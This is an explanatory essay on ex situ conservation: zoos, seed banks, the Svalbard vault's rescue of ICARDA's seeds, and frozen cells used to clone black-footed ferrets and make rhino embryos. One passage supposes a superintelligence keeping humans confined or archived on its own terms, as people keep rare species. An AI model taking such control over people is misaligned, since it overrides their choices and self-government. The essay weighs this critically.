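# Zoos, frozen zoos and seed banks: what survives when a species or a people is preserved in diminished form

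## Keeping a species alive outside its habitat

Ex situ conservation means keeping a species, or its seeds or cells, outside its natural habitat, in zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens, seed banks or freezers. Conservationists generally prefer in situ conservation, which protects a species where it lives. They turn to captivity or storage when a habitat is gone, or when hunting, disease or introduced predators are likely to kill the last individuals before anyone can remove the threat. The practice has saved some species. The European bison disappeared from the wild in 1927, survived in captivity, and returned through releases that began in 1952. Other species died out in human care, including the Pinta giant tortoise of the Galápagos, whose last known member died in captivity in 2012, as Menegassi (2023) recounts in *A Last Chance for Animals and Plants Extinct in the Wild*.

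The Convention on Biological Diversity defines both terms in *Article 2. Use of Terms*. Under *Article 9. Ex-situ Conservation*, member states should adopt ex situ measures "predominantly for the purpose of complementing in-situ measures". A zoo population is therefore meant to support the species in the wild.

### Forms of custody

The treaty does not specify what counts as outside a habitat. *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014), published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), provides a fuller definition. Under this definition, a population is ex situ when humans restrict it to less space than it would naturally use, cut it off from many of its natural ecological processes, and manage it to some degree. The custodian of such a population is whoever has the power to keep it alive and so sets the terms on which it lives.

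Storage is the most reduced form of custody. Seed banks dry seeds and hold them below freezing, which keeps the seeds of many plants alive but dormant, potentially for hundreds of years. Freezers can preserve animal sperm, eggs and living cell lines in much the same way. IUCN counts all of this as ex situ conservation, although the frozen material does not eat, move or breed. If only stored material or records of a species remain, its survival is merely archival, meaning that someone might be able to rebuild the species but nobody has yet.

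Zoos and botanic gardens keep whole living organisms. Few zoos have room for more than a handful of any large animal, so zoos treat their combined animals as one population and exchange them for breeding. Braverman (2021), in *Captive for Life*, calls the result "zooland", a closed ecosystem spread across many institutions.

Humans also manage animals that still live in natural habitat, sometimes very closely. In some Kenyan reserves, managers monitor black rhinoceroses individually, guard them from poachers, give them veterinary care, and truck them between reserves to balance the sexes and avoid inbreeding. Lacy (2012), in *Re‑thinking ex situ vs. in situ Species Conservation*, nevertheless classes these rhinos as in situ, because they live among the native plants and animals. For doubtful cases Lacy, a conservation scientist at the Chicago Zoological Society, suggests asking whether the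 animal or a manager determines its diet, mates, range and nest site. Puerto Rican crested toads, for example, long bred in a parking lot that flooded after heavy rain. Lacy counts them as in situ, since the toads chose the site and their young dispersed into the surrounding woodland. He does not count tigers in a fenced piece of forest as in situ, however natural the enclosure may look to visitors.

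The IUCN Red List assesses only wild populations, so IUCN has to define which managed populations count as wild. Its guidelines (IUCN, 2024) treat a managed population as not wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive help, such as food for most individuals or regular restocking from captivity. Anti-poaching patrols, nest boxes and fences against introduced predators do not disqualify a population. *A framework to measure the wildness of managed large vertebrate populations* (2019) scored populations under different kinds of management, and the share that counted as wild ranged from 12% to 84%, depending on the species.

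Even a wild population may need human help indefinitely. *Extinction and the Challenge of Conservation Reliance* (Scott, Wiens and colleagues, 2020) defines a species as conservation-reliant when the threats to it persist and it would decline again without continued management. The peregrine falcon does not meet this definition. The pesticide DDT had thinned its eggshells, and conservationists bred and released falcons until the threat abated and the population recovered. The falcons then no longer needed help, as All About Birds explains in *The Dilemma of Conservation Reliance*.

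### Extinct in the Wild

Seven of the Red List's nine categories form a scale of rising risk: Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. The other two are Data Deficient, for species that assessors know too little about, and Not Evaluated, for species they have not yet examined. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the categories and criteria have stayed the same since 2001, while the list has grown to 172,620 species.

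A species is Extinct in the Wild when it is known to survive only in cultivation, in captivity, or as a naturalised population well outside its past range. Assessors may presume this once exhaustive surveys throughout the historic range have failed to find a single individual. The category is one step short of extinction, but it shows almost nothing about how the survivors are doing. *Extinct in the Wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the Red List's focus on wild populations, which leaves captive ones unassessed. The botanist Thomas Abeli told Menegassi that one species in the category may have thousands of living members and another a single tree.

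Species come to survive only outside their habitat in different ways, and their keepers did not always set out to save them. On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, conservationists took two native lizard species into captivity in 2009, three years before the last wild sighting. The Socorro dove survives because collectors shipped 17 of the birds from their Mexican island to a hobbyist bird-keeper in California in 1925. They were not trying to prevent its extinction, and the dove vanished from the island decades later. Collectors wiped out the wild populations of some southern African cycads, slow-growing plants that gardeners prize, but the same trade produced the collections from which those populations might now be restored.

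### Founders, drift and inbreeding

A captive population descends from its founders, the individuals that came from the wild and left offspring. Any genetic variant the founders lacked will be missing from their descendants unless it arises again by mutation or arrives with new animals. A species that is Extinct in the Wild has no wild animals left to add.

A captive population then loses more variants by chance, because a parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene, at random. Suppose one founder in a herd of antelope carries the herd's only copy of a rare variant and leaves two calves. Each calf has an even chance of inheriting the variant, so one time in four neither does, and the herd loses it for good. Biologists call this random change in the frequency of variants genetic drift. It happens in every population but works fastest in small ones, where a few births can determine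 whether a variant survives.

The speed of the loss depends on how many animals breed, and how evenly, more than on how many there are. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, or Ne: the size of an ideal population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. Say the herd has grown to 40 antelope, half of them male. If all of them breed, and chance alone decides how many calves each one leaves, Ne is about 40. In many hoofed species, though, a few males father all the young. The standard formula for an unequal number of breeding males and females is

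Ne = (4 × males × females) ÷ (males + females)

A herd of 40 antelope in which 3 males and 15 females breed has an effective population size (Ne) of (4 × 3 × 15) ÷ (3 + 15), or 10. In each generation, a population loses on average a fraction 1/(2Ne) of its heterozygosity, the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene differ. After ten generations, a herd of 40 would keep about 88% of its initial heterozygosity if its Ne were 40, but about 60% if its Ne were 10.

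These proportions are realistic. Smith and colleagues cite an average ratio of effective to actual population size of 0.26 for captive populations of threatened animals, and most animal species that are Extinct in the Wild have populations well below the sizes geneticists recommend.

A small closed herd also becomes inbred, because every available mate is soon a relative. Relatives tend to carry the same harmful variants, many of which do no damage while the animal's other copy of the gene works. The calf of two relatives is more likely to inherit two faulty copies, so inbreeding usually lowers fertility and increases deaths among the young. To slow it, zoos record every animal's pedigree in a studbook and favour matings between animals with few close relatives in the population. This helps only as far as zoos can follow the plan. Institutions in the cooperative programmes that operate mainly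 in North America carried out 57% of the recommended transfers of animals but only 20% of the recommendations for particular animals to breed, according to an analysis that Smith and colleagues cite.

Cold storage avoids much of this because dormant seeds don't reproduce. But the stored seeds stay the same while the climate, diseases and competitors outside keep changing. Living captive populations do change, though not necessarily in useful ways, since the animals that breed best in captivity may be poorly suited to life outside it.

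### What survives and what is lost

Even if a custodian solves all of these genetic problems and the studbook shows a healthy, diverse population, the species' forest may have become farmland. The living animals may never have learned the old migration route from their elders, and they may be unable to feed themselves without a keeper. The species would survive, but much of what people had hoped to save would be lost.

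In 2021 IUCN launched the Green Status of Species, a companion to the Red List that tracks recovery. A species counts as fully recovered only if it is present, viable and ecologically functional in every part of the range it occupied before major human impacts (Grace, Bennett and colleagues, 2021, *IUCN launches Green Status of Species*). Assessors divide the range into parts and, on the default scale, give each part 0 points if the species is absent, 3 if it is present, 6 if viable and 9 if functional. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. Under IUCN's rules (2020), a species that is Extinct in the Wild counts as absent. A species with ten thousand animals in zoos and none in its range therefore scores 0%, the same as an extinct species.

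That view matches how many conservationists see the purpose of their work. Redford, Amato and colleagues (2011) compare a field that aims only to avoid extinction to one that practises "at the emergency room door" in *What Does It Mean to Successfully Conserve a (Vertebrate) Species?*. For Lacy, conservation covers both the pieces of natural systems and the processes that connect them, so saving DNA, or even live animals in zoos, is not enough. He regards captivity as an intermediate stage.

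Concern about what captivity does to a species can be taken too far. The Key deer is an endangered subspecies that lives on a few islands in Florida. Wildlife authorities refused to move even some of the deer into captivity temporarily, as insurance against a hurricane, because they felt that captivity would destroy the essence of the animal. Lacy finds the decision surprising, and it is hard to defend. Many of the deer already live among houses and gardens, where they are killed mainly by cars, and a bad enough storm could leave nothing to restore. A captive population preserves the possibility of returning a species to the wild. The Green Status allows for this in its separate estimates of future recovery, which can include reintroductions. The value of that possibility still depends on whether anyone acts on it. By 2023 the Socorro dove had spent about 37 generations in captivity, and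 no one had tried to return it to the wild.

A custodian who keeps a group alive can preserve some of at least five things while losing others. Numbers, along with the genetic diversity they carry, are the easiest to measure and the main focus of breeding programmes. Freedom concerns Lacy's question about control as it applies to individuals, namely whether they decide where to go, what to eat and with whom to mate. Welfare is how well life goes for the individual, and it does not simply follow from freedom, since a wild animal may starve and a caged one may be healthy. Culture is what members of a group learn from one another and pass on, from the song dialects of birds to human languages, and it can disappear within a generation even if no genes are lost. Self-government is a group's power to make and change the rules it lives under, and only humans have it in the full sense. The nearest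 equivalent for an animal population is the ability to persist without managers, which conservation-reliant species lack.

People who write about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, ask whether it might keep humans alive much as humans keep rare species. They disagree about whether it would have any motive to, but the answer also depends on what it would keep. A store of human genomes and digitised books would be archival survival. A few thousand people living on an island under the system's care would be reservation-style survival, in which a living group is confined to a place or a share of resources set by a stronger party. So would billions of people who kept their cities and governments but could never expand beyond a fixed allotment. The forecast "humans survive" could describe any of these futures, though they differ enormously in how much of human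 life they preserve.

### Limits of the comparison

One difference limits what the treatment of species can teach about the treatment of people: a species has no experiences of its own, and its managers may put its good ahead of that of its members. IUCN's ex situ guidelines call for welfare standards, but they also specify that a programme's primary benefit should be at a higher level than the individual. A zoo may therefore give an animal contraceptives, or send it away from its companions to breed elsewhere, to manage the pedigree. Few people would accept such treatment for the sake of humanity's gene pool. A breeding programme can therefore meet its goals and still be a poor model of a good outcome for humans.

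Nor is a people a species. All living humans belong to one species, and a people can disappear without anyone dying early, if its members scatter or their children grow up with another group's language and laws. No count of surviving humans would register the loss. (IUCN excludes humans from the Red List rules in any case.)

The other difference is that humans can say what they want. A keeper has to infer an elephant's preferences from its behaviour and health, and conservationists judge a population's circumstances largely by comparing them with those in which the species evolved. People can accept an offer of protection, refuse it, bargain over its terms, or disagree among themselves, and the life they choose need not resemble that of their ancestors. Their answers give a custodian better evidence of their preferences than any zoo has about its animals. They also create an obligation that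 zoos do not have in the same form, because a custodian who overrides a people's refusal wrongs them even if it keeps them safe and well fed.

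## The Svalbard seed vault

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is a frozen store of crop seeds on Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic. Genebanks store seeds and other plant material for breeders and researchers, and the vault keeps backup copies of their seeds so that a war, a flood or a broken freezer at one genebank does not wipe out a crop variety. The Norwegian government opened the vault in 2008 and runs it with NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank, and the Crop Trust, a foundation that helps pay for crop collections.

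A genebank that uses the vault keeps its own stock and sends a duplicate sample to Spitsbergen, dried and sealed in a foil pouch. Staff there carry the boxed pouches down a 120-metre tunnel to chambers cut into the permafrost and chilled to −18 °C. Storage is free. The depositor still owns the seeds, and only it may withdraw them.

The vault held 1,401,285 samples after its 70th deposit, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food, 2026). In October 2026, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples. These included 773 from Ukraine, the country's first deposit since 2022, according to *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (Xinhua, 2026). The vault now holds seeds from more than 130 genebanks and has room for 4.5 million samples. *Inside Svalbard* (Masud, 2026) estimates that it holds 40–50%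 of the world's unique agricultural seed collections. It accepts only food and forage crops and their relatives, so most plants that are Extinct in the Wild depend on other seed banks, if any hold them.

### How long a dry seed lives

Dry seeds age slowly, and in most species they age more slowly the drier and colder they are. In 1980 the seed scientists Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts published an equation that puts numbers on this. Ellis (2022), in *Seed ageing, survival and the improved seed viability equation; forty years on*, sets it out in two parts:

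v = Ki − p/σ

log₁₀ σ = KE − CW log₁₀ m − CH t − CQ t²

In the first part, v is the share of seeds still alive after p days, and Ki is the share alive at the start. Both are in probits, which express a percentage as a distance along a bell curve, so 50% is 0, 84.1% is 1 and 97.7% is 2. The equation assumes that the lifespans of seeds in one batch follow such a curve, with a standard deviation of σ days, so viability falls by one probit every σ days.

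The second part gives σ for particular storage conditions. In it, m is the seeds' moisture content as a percentage of their fresh weight, and t is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The other four terms are constants for the species, and for barley KE is 9.983, CW is 5.896, CH is 0.040 and CQ is 0.000428.

Suppose a farmer stores barley in a shed at 20 °C with a moisture content of 12%, and 97.7% of the seeds are alive. Then

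log₁₀ σ = 9.983 − (5.896 × log₁₀ 12) − (0.040 × 20) − (0.000428 × 20²) ≈ 2.65

which makes σ about 446 days. After 15 months, viability would be down to 84.1%. If the farmer first dried the barley to 7% moisture, the same decline would take about 29 years. At 7% moisture and −10 °C, it would take about 620 years. Drying lengthens storage life about 24 times in this example, and cooling lengthens it another 21 times.

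The six-century lifespan for barley is a prediction from the equation, which researchers have applied successfully only down to about −13 °C. Even the vault's −18 °C therefore requires some extrapolation. Extrapolated further, the equation implies that barley would last longest at −47 °C and deteriorate faster in deeper cold, but Ellis says no evidence supports this. Drying seeds below a moisture content of 2–6%, depending on the species, brings little or no further benefit.

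Some seeds do not survive drying, though more than 90% of seed plants produce seeds that do. Botanists call these seeds orthodox if they also keep longer as they become drier and colder. Even slight drying damages recalcitrant seeds, such as those of cacao and mango, but if they go into a freezer wet, ice destroys their cells. Coffee seeds are intermediate. They survived drying to about 9% moisture and a year at 15 °C, but deteriorated faster when stored drier or cooler. Genebanks keep such species as living plants in fields, as plantlets in laboratory vessels, or as tissue in liquid nitrogen.

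### Testing and regrowing

Two batches of the same species can also age at different rates, partly because farmers harvest them at different stages of ripeness. Hay and Whitehouse (2017), in *Rethinking the approach to viability monitoring in seed genebanks*, conclude that a genebank cannot set a reliable schedule for each batch from the equation and one initial test. Staff have to keep taking seeds out of storage, sowing them and counting how many germinate.

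Standards from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) generally call for regrowing a batch when viability falls to 85%. Most of the seeds are still alive at that point, but Ellis and Roberts showed that the proportion of dead seeds indicates how much the living ones have aged. In a varied sample, waiting longer also risks losing the plant types whose seeds die soonest. ECPGR's *Maize Crop specific standards* (2025) sets out the FAO recommendation to test seeds after a third of the time viability is expected to take to fall to 85% of its initial level, and at least every 40 years.

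The tests use up seeds, so genebanks prefer small samples, which can give misleading results. If 23 of 25 seeds germinate, the result is 92%, but Hay and Whitehouse calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 98%. There is roughly a one-in-four chance that the batch has already reached the threshold. Hay and Whitehouse also suspect that staff may unintentionally favour results that keep a batch above it.

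Regrowing all the seeds often as a precaution would cause other problems, because each new generation loses some variants through genetic drift and conditions in the genebank's field favour some plants over others. Stray pollen can also fertilise the plants, and someone can mislabel a packet. The best policy is to regrow seeds as rarely as their condition allows.

Depositors test their own stocks outside the vault and send fresh duplicates when the old ones need replacing. If a depositor stops, its seeds in Svalbard will keep ageing and nobody will check them.

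### The ICARDA withdrawal

The vault's main test came from Syria, where the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had a genebank at Tel Hadya, south of Aleppo. The genebank held about 141,000 accessions, or separately catalogued samples. Many were traditional varieties or wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentil and chickpea from the Fertile Crescent, where agriculture began, and some probably no longer grew in any field.

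ICARDA was among the vault's first depositors in 2008. When war broke out in Syria in March 2011, it had already sent duplicates of more than 100,000 accessions. Its staff got another 14,363 out in three shipments between 2012 and January 2014, and the last staff had to leave Tel Hadya later that year. By then Svalbard held 116,476 of ICARDA's accessions, roughly four-fifths of its collection.

In 2015 the cold store at ICARDA's genebank still worked, according to Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow*, but staff could not use the surrounding land to replenish the seeds. Without fields, ICARDA could not replace ageing stock or keep sending out its usual total of around 25,000 samples a year, so it decided to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco.

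In September 2015 ICARDA made the first withdrawal from the vault. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*, it took out 38,073 accessions, which its staff sowed that November. It collected 54,354 more in 2017. By its own count, it withdrew the last 24,049 accessions of its original deposit in 2019.

The packets contained too few seeds to share with breeders, so ICARDA had to multiply them first. Cultivated cereals are relatively easy to grow in bulk, thousands of accessions at a time. Species that readily cross with their neighbours need isolation, so the station in Lebanon has 240 cages for them, many with bumblebees to carry the pollen. ICARDA expected the whole job to take until 2030 or later.

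The seeds from the first two withdrawals all germinated well, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. By April 2020 the two new genebanks held about 145,000 accessions, slightly more than the old one had before the war. That total includes new material, however, and some gaps remained. The pea collection, for example, was still about a third smaller. By September 2020 ICARDA had also put 81,007 fresh duplicates back in the vault.

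ITA (2026), the Italian trade agency, describes extensive looting and destruction at Tel Hadya in Syria. It cites the head of ICARDA's genetic resources team as saying that the site lost its entire original seed collection. ICARDA is working there again, and Food Online (2026) mentions a new seed health laboratory in Aleppo.

Charlotte Lusty of the Crop Trust calls the rescue "concrete evidence" that the global system of genebanks works. Her organisation helps to run the vault, but the record supports her. Other institutes held some duplicates of ICARDA's seeds, but these varied in age and were scattered across institutes with different legal agreements. Svalbard had the largest and freshest supply.

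Still, the oldest seeds had spent only 11 years in the vault, so the withdrawal did not test storage over centuries. Its success also depended on ICARDA still having its scientists, its records, donors willing to pay for a decade of work, and two countries that offered it land. Seeds are also an easy case, because they can grow into whole plants in ordinary soil, while frozen animal cells cannot grow into animals on their own.

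### Knowledge, soil and evolution

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Celebration Meets Urgency at Latest Seed Vault Opening in Svalbard* (2025) describes crops from the Philippines and Peru as embodying "generations of farmers' knowledge and culture". This is partly true, because the crops' genes reflect farmers' choices about which plants to sow from each year. But a seed carries no instructions for planting, storing or cooking the crop. Some bitter Andean potatoes, for example, are safe to eat only after farmers have frozen, soaked and dried them. A genebank can write such methods down, but someone who has never used them will have to learn from the notes.

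The vault also does not store the organisms that crops depend on. Lentils and chickpeas get much of their nitrogen from bacteria that live in nodules on their roots, and they tend to grow poorly in soil without suitable bacteria unless the farmer adds some. Laboratories can keep these bacteria separately, but seeds from Svalbard do not come with the living soil of the field where the crop used to grow.

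Stored seeds also stop evolving, which can matter within a few years. Franks, Sim and Weis (2007), in *Rapid evolution of flowering time by an annual plant*, studied field mustard, a weed that lives for a single season. They collected seeds at two sites in southern California in 1997 and more in 2004. In between, from 2000 onwards, a drought shortened the growing seasons. Plants that flower late in a short season may die before their seeds ripen, so the researchers expected the mustard to have evolved to flower earlier.

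Storage and the condition of the mother plants might affect growth, so they first raised a generation from the old and new seeds in a greenhouse. They crossed 1997 plants with each other, 2004 plants with each other, and the two groups together. They grew the offspring in shared pots, with one plant of each type from each site, and watered them to imitate short, medium and long seasons.

The mustard had changed. At the site with moister soil, the 2004 line flowered about 8.5 days earlier than the 1997 line. At the drier site, where plants already flowered early, the difference was 1.9 days. Crosses between the two years flowered roughly midway between them, which suggests that the differences are inherited and their effects add together. Under the short season, 75% of the 2004 plants from the moister site survived, compared with 60% of the crosses and 50% of the 1997 plants. Among plants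 from the drier site, survival did not differ between the generations.

Franks and colleagues also checked whether natural selection was strong enough to explain the change. They used the breeder's equation:

R = n × S × h²

R is the expected change in a trait, n is the number of generations, and S is the strength of selection per generation. The heritability, h², is the share of variation in the trait due to additive genetic differences. For the moister site, they estimated S at −7.67 days and h² at 0.46, so seven generations should have advanced flowering by 7 × 7.67 × 0.46, or about 25 days. The actual shift was only a third of that. However, they had measured selection in a single drought year, and the drought probably affected only five of the seven generations. Greenhouse conditions may also have inflated the heritability. Even with these caveats, selection was more than strong enough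 to produce the observed shift.

*Rapid genome‐wide evolution in Brassica rapa populations following drought* later compared DNA from the same populations before and after the drought and found evolution across the genome. The researchers had seen no noticeable fall in plant numbers, so genetic drift in a tiny surviving population is a less likely cause.

After seven years in storage, seeds from the moister site produced plants that were clearly worse at surviving a dry season than their relatives in the field. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sow old seeds without tending the plants. It matters less to plant breeders, who often want a single trait, such as disease resistance, to cross into a modern variety. Stored seeds may also preserve variants that a drought makes rare but that would be useful again in wetter years. Franks and colleagues wanted more seeds stored, and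 proposed a coordinated effort to collect them from many species so that biologists could repeat the comparison.

### On-farm conservation

Farmers can keep a crop evolving by continuing to grow it, which conservationists call on-farm conservation. In Peru's Potato Park, near Cusco, six Quechua communities have committed to the "repatriation, restoration and sustainable management" of native potato diversity, as quoted by Island Press. Their potatoes are exposed to each year's frosts, pests and diseases, and the growers decide which ones to replant. Children can learn the work by doing it. The communities also keep control of the crop, whereas a breeder who orders a sample from a genebank may never meet the people whose ancestors developed it.

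Potatoes show especially well why a crop should be grown as well as stored as frozen seed. Farmers plant tubers, which produce genetic copies of the parent. The seeds from the plant's berries each contain a new mixture of genes, so a packet of them in Svalbard can preserve much of a variety's genetic material without preserving the variety itself. To keep the exact variety, genebanks have to maintain it as a living plant or as frozen tissue.

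Farms lose diversity too. LA Weekly reported that the growing of traditional potatoes had declined steeply over a few decades and that some varieties were close to disappearing. Disease or a bad season can destroy a village's planting stock, and a family may give up an old variety because another sells better. Even the Potato Park has needed a genebank. FAO's *Peruvian "guardians" lead Potato Park to a secure future* reports that of the 1,345 accessions the park's communities were conserving, 410 were varieties returned by the International Potato Center in Peru.

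Genebanks reply that their collections and on-farm conservation complement each other. The International Potato Center has reintroduced 1,519 native accessions to 135 Andean communities since 1997, after clearing them of viruses that reduce yields, according to its *Growing resilience*. In the organisation's *Partnership for biodiversity*, the Crop Trust economist Nelissa Jamora says that "On-farm crop diversity is essential", because a single disease can devastate farms that all grow the same thing.

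In August 2015 leaders from the Potato Park deposited seeds in the Svalbard vault. Their communities had produced them with the centre's help. *Potatoes in the Arctic* (2015) presents the deposit as a welcome example of conservation on farms and in seed banks working together. One of the vault's founding partners told The Scientist that there was "simply no way to separate the people from potatoes in the Andes", and called the Arctic deposit a good insurance policy.

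Frozen storage and on-farm conservation each cover some of the other's weaknesses, as the genebanks rightly say, but they are not equally easy to sustain. Frozen seeds need electricity, a budget and a small staff to regrow them occasionally. On-farm conservation needs many families to keep planting old varieties, including some that may earn them less than modern ones. An international fund for crop diversity had supported more than 80 projects by 2020, mainly for conservation on farms in developing countries. Such funding can make it easier for farmers to keep planting old varieties, but they remain free to stop, and some would have good reasons to.

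## Frozen cells of ferrets and rhinoceroses

The Frozen Zoo in San Diego, California, is the world's largest collection of living animal cells. The pathologist Kurt Benirschke founded it in 1975, two decades before Dolly the sheep showed that a cell from an adult's body could give rise to a new mammal. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Frozen Zoo* describes a store of cell lines, sperm and eggs, all held at −196 °C in liquid nitrogen.

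Most of the cells come from animals that have just died. Marlys Houck, the collection's curator, told NBC San Diego that staff can collect living samples 24 to 48 hours after death. They grow the cells in a warm nutrient solution and freeze them in vials. Biologists call the cells grown from one animal's tissue a cell line. Thawed cells can multiply, so a laboratory can use some and refreeze the rest, but ordinary body cells eventually stop dividing.

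The collection has cell lines from more than 11,500 animals of 1,337 species, according to the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance. That is an average of fewer than nine per species. In August 2026 the Alliance (2026) announced a partnership to link frozen samples with the health and care records that zoos keep in a shared database.

### Cloning a black-footed ferret

Black-footed ferrets live on the North American prairie and eat mainly burrowing rodents called prairie dogs. People exterminated prairie dogs across much of the ferret's range, disease killed many of the remaining ferrets, and by 1979 biologists presumed the species extinct. In 1981, a ranch dog near Meeteetse, Wyoming, brought home a dead ferret. Biologists found a surviving colony nearby and eventually took 18 ferrets into captivity, of which seven bred, according to The Colorado Sun.

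Willa, a wild-caught female black-footed ferret, died in 1988 and left no surviving descendants, but the Frozen Zoo kept some of her body cells. *Evolving conservation* (vonHoldt, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that zoos have produced about 140 black-footed ferrets by artificial insemination, some with sperm frozen for 10 to 20 years. Body cells are harder to use than sperm, because they cannot fertilise an egg or develop into an embryo by themselves.

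The solution was somatic cell nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly the sheep. In 2018 the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which leads the ferret's recovery programme, permitted the non-profit Revive & Restore to begin research on cloning the species. The company ViaGen did the laboratory work. Using eggs from domestic ferrets, a related species, spared the few breeding black-footed females.

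Scientists collected eggs from sedated domestic ferrets, let the eggs mature, and used pipettes to remove each egg's nucleus, which contains nearly all of its DNA. They put the contents of one of Willa's cells into each emptied egg and applied an electric charge to start it dividing, as National Geographic describes. A body cell has a full set of genes but uses only some of them, so the egg has to reset the new nucleus before that nucleus can direct the growth of a whole animal. *A Road Map for 21st Century Genetic Restoration* calls this step essential.

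ViaGen implanted the resulting embryos in a domestic ferret, and one survived. The surrogate moved to the government's ferret centre in Colorado partway through the pregnancy (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2021). She gave birth there to Elizabeth Ann, a clone of Willa, on 10 December 2020. Two more clones of Willa, Noreen and Antonia, were born in May 2023.

The clones are not exact copies of Willa, because they have her nuclear genes but a domestic ferret's mitochondria. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and an embryo gets them from the egg. *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* reports that geneticists confirmed the same kind of mismatch in a Przewalski's horse that ViaGen cloned with a domestic horse's egg.

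Breeders can remove the domestic mitochondria without losing Willa's nuclear genes. A female clone passes her mitochondria to all her kits, but her sons do not pass them on. If a son mates with a female from outside Willa's line, their kits will have ordinary black-footed ferret mitochondria and, on average, a quarter of their nuclear genes from Willa.

Elizabeth Ann never bred. In 2022 vets had to remove her uterus and ovaries after finding fluid in the uterus; the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service did not attribute the condition to cloning. According to the Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024), Antonia mated with a male named Urchin and had three kits in June 2024. Two survived, a female named Sibert and a male named Red Cloud.

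Four more litters, totaling six females and six males, followed in summer 2025. Antonia, Noreen, Sibert and Red Cloud were among the parents, so the litters included Willa's genetic grandchildren. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins*. Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later* counts 15 ferrets in the breeding population that carry Willa's genes.

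### What an eighth founder adds

All other living black-footed ferrets descend from the same seven founders, and Willa is now the eighth. Those seven have had more than 11,000 descendants in captivity since 1987, and about 650 ferrets are alive today, in breeding centres and at a few release sites.

Revive & Restore's *Black-Footed Ferret Genetic Rescue* states that Willa's genome held nearly three times more genetic diversity than the current population. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) makes the narrower claim that it held three times more unique variations. That is easier to defend, since one animal has at most two versions of any gene and a population can have many. The project began by sequencing only four ferrets, including Willa, so the figure is a rough guide to what her line can contribute.

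Willa's line can restore variants that the seven founders' descendants have lost to genetic drift since the 1980s, and add some that they never had. Her cells have stayed as they were over that time. Counting founders understates the gain because it leaves out this drift. On average, a group of N unrelated founders has a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of the heterozygosity of the population they came from, which is about 93% for seven founders and 94% for eight.

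If the clones have only a few kits, they may still fail by chance to pass on a variant of which Willa had a single copy. With six kits, the risk is below 2%. Frozen cells have an advantage over a living founder here because a laboratory can make another clone and breed it.

Willa came from the same small colony as the other founders, so her cells cannot restore genetic variants that existed only in ferrets elsewhere on the prairie. Those ferrets died out before anyone froze a sample.

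### The northern white rhinoceros

The northern white rhinoceros, a subspecies of the white rhinoceros, has only two living members, Najin and her daughter Fatu. Both were born in a Czech zoo and have lived at Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya since 2009. The conservancy was still home to the last two on 1 December 2026, according to the African Wildlife Foundation's *AWF Statement on the Investigation at Ol Pejeta Conservancy*.

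Neither female can carry a pregnancy. An international consortium called BioRescue has therefore collected their eggs since August 2019 and flown them to a laboratory in Cremona, Italy. The laboratory matures the eggs, fertilises them with thawed sperm from dead bulls, and freezes any embryos that develop. Unlike the ferret clones, these embryos are entirely northern white, including their mitochondria.

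The first eight collections yielded 119 eggs, only 14 of which became embryos, according to BioRescue. All 14 came from Fatu's eggs, 11 fertilized with sperm from a bull named Suni and three with sperm from another, Angalifu. The team stopped collecting eggs from Najin in 2021 after an ethical review. By April 2026 the total had reached 39 embryos, according to Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026).

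The planned surrogates are southern white rhinos, the other, far more numerous subspecies. BioRescue first tested the method with a southern white embryo, and in late 2023 it achieved the first rhino pregnancy from in vitro fertilisation. The surrogate, Curra, then caught a bacterial infection and died within an hour of falling ill, according to IFLScience.

BioRescue began transferring northern white embryos in July 2024 and attempted two more transfers, in December 2024 and May 2025. After the December attempt, vets saw a change in the surrogate's uterus that suggested a pregnancy, but tests did not confirm any northern white DNA, according to Safari Park Dvůr Králové's *BioRescue scientists produced three new embryos* (2025). Three more transfers in the second half of 2025 also failed to produce a lasting pregnancy. BioRescue has since added two southern white females that have already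 had calves.

Six failed transfers are discouraging but not conclusive. If each transfer had a 10% chance of success, six in a row would fail about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). With a 40% chance, all six would fail less than 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 40%. At most 33 of the 39 embryos remain, and at a 10% success rate they would produce about three calves.

Those calves would all have the same mother and might have only a few fathers between them, so the herd would start with little genetic diversity. BioRescue hopes to solve this by making eggs from stem cells. Researchers can turn ordinary body cells into pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Teams at the University of Osaka and the Max Delbrück Center in Berlin are trying to turn such cells into working rhino eggs. If they succeed, rhinos that died without calves could become founders,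 as Willa did, provided that someone froze suitable cells. The consortium would still need to produce calves from those eggs, which it has not yet done even with natural eggs.

### What a frozen cell needs

Both programmes depend on a living relative. The ferret project had a relative that people breed in large numbers and an established captive population for the clones to join. Fronteras Desk's *Ferret cloned from frozen cells could improve prospects for endangered species* quotes a conservation scientist who thinks ferrets suit cloning for these reasons but doubts that it would work for a wide array of species.

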